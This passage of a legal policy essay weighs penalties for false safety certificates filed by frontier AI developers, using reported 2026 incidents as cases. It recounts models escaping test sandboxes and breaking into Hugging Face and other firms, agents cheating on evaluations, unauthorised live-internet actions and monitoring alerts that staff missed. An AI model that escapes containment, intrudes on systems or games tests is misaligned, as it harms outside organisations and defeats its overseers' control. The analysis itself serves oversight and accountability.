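Weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a high cybersecurity risk, in February 2026. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such a model in case it acted deceptively or against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

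If OpenAI misread its framework honestly and reasonably, its statement that it had complied might fall within the exception. The exception would not cover the release itself, which would still have broken the framework. The dispute would then be about what the company had promised, and a developer that drafts its own promise can benefit from any ambiguity in it. The state does not appear to have announced a penalty over the complaint.

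California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has done more about the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. His office was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

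Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading its customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, or isolated environments, strong enough to stop a model from escaping and doing damage. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

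The statement at issue closely resembles the isolation certificate, except that nobody signed it. Yet the first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, and does not cite SB 53. The complaint gives no reason, but the older law has clear advantages for the state. Under it, a court need not decide whether OpenAI's assurances were reasonable, or whether they concerned a catastrophe of the size SB 53 defines. The court can also order the company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine.

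Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million, the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The court could find many more violations if it counts each person or communication separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. In the complaint, he repeatedly accuses the company of acting knowingly. The state doesn't have to prove knowledge to win a claim over a misleading statement, but it could raise the penalty.

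OpenAI has not conceded that its assurances were misleading. A spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company may also argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false. The state will probably do better with a claim that a sandbox could contain the models, because that is easier to test. No court has ruled on these issues.

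Another AI company, Cruise, has already received a criminal fine over a false safety report. One of its driverless cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet, but the company's account to federal regulators left out the dragging. The following year, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine.

The regulatory record also hurt Cruise and General Motors in the investors' lawsuit. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact. As Pao and colleagues explain, the court compared this with what the company had to tell regulators, and found the difference large enough for the investors to allege both falsehood and intent. AI disclosure laws will create many more such records. If a developer tells New York's regulator in May that its isolation failed, then tells investors in June that its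 testing is secure, it will have supplied much of the evidence for a case against it. Investors filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023.

Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to document the basis for each AI claim before making it, which is what a negligence standard should encourage. They also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public statements, because a court is less likely to measure it against a technical definition. This is sound advice for a client, but it suggests that current law still rewards companies for making claims nobody can check.

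### The White House accord and the next Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, and it carries no penalty.

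A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells customers that an outside auditor checks its controls and no such auditor exists, the FTC or a state could treat that as deceptive under existing law. They would find it harder to act against a company that hired a lenient auditor, because the accord would first have to define an adequate audit.

Congress has moved slowly on the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance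 it without him. Unless the current Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The rewrite could change which standard of fault applies. Trahan's office said the July version would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a developer that made an honest but careless claim in a transparency report could have avoided penalties under all three. The new version would override only less stringent state laws, according to the Politico report. California's rule on false statements requires less fault, so it would probably survive even if Congress keeps the word "knowingly".

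## How an attestation without proof of intent would apply to frontier AI developers

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had reached other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nearly all of these tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. No attestation of the kind described here was in force, so no developer had certified that its tests were isolated, and none could be penalised for a false certificate. The incidents are still a good test case for such a regime, because the developers have described what they believed about their test environments and what was true.

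### Four statements and the fault each one suits

Suppose a legislature prescribes a short form, which a frontier developer files with a regulator before it releases a model. The chief executive and the head of security sign it for the company. It contains four statements, given here with invented details:

1. Tests run: "Between 1 and 14 September we ran the tests in Annex A on version 7.2 of the model. Annex B gives every result, including runs we stopped or discarded."
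2. Isolation: "During those tests, no machine available to the model, whether ours or a contractor's, could exchange data with the public internet, except to download the software packages in Annex C."
3. Compliance: "Since our last certificate we have followed version 4 of our safety framework, apart from the departures in Annex D."
4. Residual risk: "On this evidence, we judge the remaining risk acceptable. Annex E gives our reasons and the objections of staff who disagreed."

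The first statement is a claim about procedure, so it suits strict liability, but it can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) found that, in the evaluation that led to the breach of Hugging Face, most of the agents involved already had the right answer through cheating. A reader would take a table of such scores as a measure of skill, so Annex B should report how the model passed as well as how often.

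Isolation also suits strict liability, because a developer can easily check for an open connection and demand the same check from a contractor. A penalty seems less fair when the isolation software had a flaw that nobody knew about, though a firm that tests models for their skill at finding unknown flaws should expect them to find some. The firm can remove the package server, add a second barrier, or decline to claim that the environment was sealed. A strict penalty makes it choose among these, whereas under a negligence rule a firm that had met the usual standard of care could leave the server in place.

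The compliance statement suits a negligence standard under which the developer must prove that it took care. The developer writes its own framework, which may contain a hundred promises, many of them using words such as "appropriate" or "sufficient". If every honest misreading led to a fine, the developer's lawyers would remove the promises. Annex D lets a developer that has fallen short sign truthfully.

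Neither standard suits the judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no later event can clearly prove it false. The regulator should treat that judgement like the opinions in *Omnicare* and penalise it only if it is insincere or omits something that makes it misleading. The regulator can still penalise false statements of fact in Annex E without proof of intent.

After filing, the developer keeps the raw connection logs, and inspectors can test the network themselves. If they find a material falsehood in the first two statements, the developer pays a penalty, however careful it was. The two signers avoid personal penalties if they prove that they made a reasonable investigation, as directors can under section 11 of the Securities Act. A developer that finds its own error and reports it within 21 days pays a smaller penalty.

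Developers should file the certificate before a release and also every three months for models they use only in-house. According to OpenAI (2026), the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A certificate due only before a release would not have covered it.

### What the developers believed, and what was true

Anthropic's case is the simplest. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it believed the test machines had no internet access. The machines belonged to Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for several developers, and a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic says Irregular didn't know either. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered the systems of real organisations.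 Three organisations were affected, and the earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI, Meta and Google had the same problem with the same tester, Irregular. In a notice of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said Irregular's tests of its models were "intended to be isolated from the internet" but had been misconfigured. Meta confirmed its incident to Fortune (2026) two days later. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had "inadvertently" connected one of its models to the internet.

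Google's models entered three companies' systems in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the environment was not supposed to have internet access and that Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July. Google made sure the three companies knew, but it saw no need to tell the public because the models had done no damage. It confirmed the breaches in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them.

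Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* agrees that nobody meant to make the connection available. It traces the problem to one test scenario, while Anthropic describes three.

OpenAI's beliefs about the test environment from which models breached Hugging Face are harder to establish. On 21 July OpenAI called it "a highly isolated environment", with network access only for installing software packages. The company later said that staff had tested and validated the environment, and that the models had escaped it by using previously unknown flaws. But in late May one team at OpenAI had seen a model with forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When security staff dealt with a related fault on 5 July, the leaders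 responsible did not grasp the significance of what others had seen. Tests resumed, and by 11 July models were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in another set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then took actions on the live internet that the Institute had not authorised. An honest developer would have written "internet access was on" instead of signing the isolation statement, and would have owed no penalty under any standard. The form must require developers to disclose when internet access was on, because otherwise they could avoid the penalty by leaving the connection open and saying nothing about it.

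### The same facts under three standards

The table assumes that each developer had signed the isolation statement for the tests in question.

| Tests | What the developer believed | What was true | Knowledge | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Irregular | No internet access | Connected by mistake | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | No internet access | Connected by mistake | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
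| Meta, at Irregular | Apparently no internet access | Connected by mistake | Not liable | Probably liable | Liable |
| Google, at Irregular | Apparently no internet access | Connected by mistake | Not liable, unless it signed after Irregular told it | Probably liable | Liable |
| OpenAI, in-house | Highly isolated, though one team had seen otherwise | Models could reach the internet | Depends on whose knowledge counts | Probably not liable before late May, probably liable afterwards | Liable |

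Nearly everyone would have escaped penalties under a standard that required knowledge. The exception is OpenAI's in-house tests, where the result depends on how the rule defines a company's knowledge. If the company is treated as knowing whatever any employee knows, a certificate signed in June would have been knowingly false. If only the signers' knowledge counts, it would probably have been an honest mistake, and OpenAI would have benefited because its team's observation never reached them.

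"Probably liable" in the negligence column is a guess about what a court would decide. In the developers' favor, they had hired a specialist, Irregular, which says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The break-ins were also hard to find by reading transcripts. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six affected. But a careful firm could have checked for the internet connection instead, and Anthropic itself lists validating every internet path beforehand among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

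Showing that nobody in the industry checked its testers' networks might not excuse the developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. A connection test is at least as cheap compared with the damage from a break-in at an unrelated company.

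Practice has also changed fast. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments with no internet access, and Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. A developer that skipped the check in April could argue that it was following custom, but that argument would be much weaker for a developer that skipped it in October, even though no legislature had changed the rule in between. Under strict liability, the date would not affect whether either developer was liable.

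Strict liability would also give companies less reason to withhold details of incidents like these. Anthropic's list of measures that might have helped is useful to every other developer, but under a negligence standard it reads like an admission. Anthropic also attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a negligence case would depend on who had misunderstood what. A company facing such a case would publish less. If it owes the penalty regardless of fault, explaining what went wrong doesn't add to its liability, at least to the regulator.

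Under a strict rule, one tester's mistake would have led to four penalties, which is the rule's most troubling result in this case. Each penalty would be for a separate statement that a different developer could have checked, so in principle this is not double punishment, but in practice the total might far exceed the harm. The regulator could reduce each penalty when several certificates fail for the same reason, as long as every developer still pays enough to make checking worthwhile.

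The firms differ more under the 21-day limit for corrections than under the fault standards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found its first three incidents by the next day, and published them on the 30th. If the period starts when any employee has good reason to suspect an error, as under the Environmental Protection Agency's policy, OpenAI's would have started in late May and ended in mid-June, five weeks before it disclosed anything. Google's would have ended around 20 August. None of the firms actually had this duty, and a developer that owed a report in June might have handled the warning differently.

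Anthropic's experience also shows why the wording of a correction matters. The statement "We reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents" was true in July and remained true after a fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. "There were three incidents" would have been false, even if made honestly, and a rule that needs no proof of intent would have penalised it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the size of the search behind the full account.

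### What a $1 million cap does

Strict liability would have covered all five cases in the table, but the penalty must also be large enough to deter false claims. Under the earlier formula, a developer that cannot test its claim signs if it thinks the chance of error is below *b*/(*dF*), its gain divided by the average penalty for a false claim. With the same gain of $20 million and one in four chance of punishment as before, and a single penalty of $1 million, the limit for a first violation in the state laws, this threshold is 80. Since no probability can exceed one, the developer profits from signing even a claim it knows is false.

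The size of the penalty needed depends on what the developer can do to check its claim. The table uses the same illustrative gain and chance of punishment, and assumes that any test gives the right answer.

| Aim | Penalty needed | Violations at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that is certainly false stops paying | More than $80 million | More than 80 |
| The developer runs a $30,000 test whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of error | About $82 million | 83 |
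| The developer runs a $3 million test whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of error | $320 million | 320 |
| With no test available, the developer stays silent whenever it sees more than a 5% chance of error | $1.6 billion | 1,600 |

The last figure, though alarming, applies to claims that nobody can check, and those should not carry a strict penalty. For isolation, the test costs so little that a penalty slightly above the break-even point would have nearly as much effect as a larger one, but even that penalty would have to be about 80 times the cap.

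A court could close the gap by counting many violations. Anthropic's incidents would give one violation if Irregular is right about the single scenario, three if each incident counts, and six if each affected run counts, all far short of the 80 needed. Counting each day as a violation gives a much higher total. The earliest of the incidents Anthropic first reported date to April, and it stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, so the count is between 85 and 114 days if the machines were connected throughout. At $1 million a day, that is just enough. OpenAI's in-house environment first let a model reach the internet on 26 May, and the company began stopping the tests on 19 July. The penalty would therefore be at most $55 million for 55 days. After allowing for the chance of escaping punishment, that averages about $14 million, which is less than the $20 million the claim would earn.

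Whether a given fine deters can therefore depend on how long a fault happens to last. Counting violations by run is worse, because a developer that tests more pays more for the same misconfiguration. If every run in an open environment counted, a developer that ran thousands of careful tests could owe billions of dollars, while one that ran ten would owe $10 million.

Counting penalties by the day lets a developer limit its loss by finding a fault early, but it also discourages the developer from reporting a fault it finds late. Suppose the penalty is $1 million a day, and hiding a fault would let it run for 100 days and cost the developer $25 million on average. A developer that finds the fault on day 10 would report it and pay $10 million. One that finds it on day 60 would have to pay $60 million if it reported, so it would keep quiet. A legislature that counts by day therefore needs to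 cap the total for any developer that reports promptly after discovery, however old the fault.

A simpler design counts each false statement as one violation and sets the maximum penalty as a share of annual revenue. At 3%, the figure in the EU's AI Act, the maximum would be $80 million for a developer with revenue of about $2.7 billion and $1.6 billion for one with revenue of about $53 billion.

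### What reformers have proposed

Existing proposals contain parts of this regime but mostly omit strict liability. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that developers report on their own capabilities and safety tests "without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation". It would adapt personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls from the American accounting law. It would also bar companies from escaping responsibility by treating an AI system as a legal person.

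The summer's events are the best argument for the internal controls. Word of what OpenAI's team saw in late May did not reach the people who needed it, and the company now says that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. A fifth statement on the form could cover this: "Staff who see a model reach a forbidden network must report it to the head of security within a day, and we tested this procedure last month." Copying the accounting law would not settle the question of fault, however, because courts have not settled it for that law either. The preprint also calls for a regime that covers whether a system is appropriate to deploy. That is a judgement much like the fourth statement, and an officer who personally guaranteed it would be liable if it proved wrong, however careful they had been.

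*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), relies more on government inspection than on signed claims. The federal government would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and examine whether each developer met them. The standards would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, including on models they use only internally. Each developer would name an officer responsible for its framework.

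These developers would also report on how much of their AI research was being done by AI systems, both every quarter and within four business days of any material change. ARI wants the reports to be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work, with the developer's own estimates only as a supplement. Such figures would suit a rule that needs no proof of intent well, but ARI would penalise only "knowingly false statements" in the reports and failures to keep records, and would protect developers that correct their own errors in good faith. A similar rule for claims about isolation would have penalised none of Irregular's customers for what they believed in May.

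ARI would answer that an examiner can find a violation without a false statement. If the federal standard requires a sealed test environment, an open one violates the standard whatever anyone signed. That is a good answer where the government knows what to require and has enough examiners, and for something as simple as a network connection, an examination may be better than a certificate. A signature adds most where the rules let the developer choose its safeguards, because the developer then has to state which ones it used. Having to sign also makes a named person ask whether the claim is true before an examiner arrives.

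Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what care was reasonable, and that a developer with thorough records can reduce its liability. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can reduce liability. The argument holds under a negligence standard but not under strict liability, where such records are no defence.

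They also suggest federal certification on the model of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the US nuclear industry pays for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. A cap gives developers a reason to submit to certification voluntarily. But combining a cap on liability for harm with a low penalty for false certificates would be a mistake, because a developer would gain protection against catastrophic claims while risking very little if its certificate were false.

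### Objections

Developers can reasonably say that the science is not ready. After its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and called the field "unsettled science". A company that had honestly certified its model's behaviour would have been wrong, and more effort might not have prevented the error. That is a decisive argument against strict liability for the fourth statement, but it has little bearing on the isolation statement. The penalty therefore works best on the claims that are least informative about whether a model is dangerous, though it can at least make the evidence accurate for those who have to judge.

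A second worry is that system cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models, would become less candid. In July, OpenAI's disclosure helped to uncover false beliefs at several other companies, none of which paid OpenAI for it. Anthropic began its review two days after the disclosure and on 27 July told Irregular what it had found. Irregular notified OpenAI on the 29th and Google at about the same time. If OpenAI had said less for fear of a strict penalty, some of those connections might still be open. However, Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI could not have relied on the matter staying secret.

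The best protection is to apply the strict penalty only to the short form and leave the system card under a rule that excuses reasonable, good-faith statements. This gives developers a reason to move awkward facts from the form to the card, so the form has to prescribe what they must state. Removing the penalty for mistakes also does not guarantee openness. Google faced no such penalty and still decided not to tell the public. A duty to report broken isolation would have produced that disclosure.

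The regime would burden small developers more than large ones. Large developers have compliance staff, and a fixed fine of $80 million that would barely affect them could close a start-up. A threshold like ARI's exempts most small firms, and a fine based on turnover removes much of the remaining difference. The effect on outside testers is harder to avoid. A developer that is strictly liable for a contractor's network will want the contractor to cover its losses, and few start-ups can promise $80 million. Developers might then move their tests in-house, where fewer outsiders would see the results. The regulator could limit how much of a penalty a developer may pass on, so that the developer still has a reason to check the tester's network itself. None of Irregular's four customers seems to have done this well enough.

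The stakes may also be much higher than in the earlier calculation. If a release worth $1 billion depends on the certificate, signing a claim that is certainly false is profitable until the penalty exceeds $4 billion, and without a test, holding the threshold at 5% would take a penalty of $80 billion. No legislature will set such fines. Raising the chance of discovery is more realistic, and an inspector can easily check isolation by trying the connection before the tests begin. If that raised the chance from one in four to nine in ten, the break-even penalty would fall from $4 billion to $1.1 billion, or from $80 million to $22 million at the lower stakes. Without inspectors, the chance may be well below one in four. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not, and Google's breaches stayed out of the news for four months.

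A fine does not help after a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues note that the harm from a misaligned system, like that from a reactor meltdown, could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. A penalty for a false statement can come before any such harm occurs. In the summer of 2026, a few break-ins exposed false beliefs about isolation while every developer involved could still have paid a fine. The next false belief may not come to light before a catastrophe, and a developer that sincerely misjudges an extreme risk will sign the fourth statement without hesitation.

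In those cases, the government needs the power to stop a test or release before it happens. ARI would allow emergency orders that lapse after 72 hours unless officials go to court, where they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A certificate that an inspector had just shown to be false could be part of that evidence, particularly if the developer was still running the model in the environment it had described as sealed.
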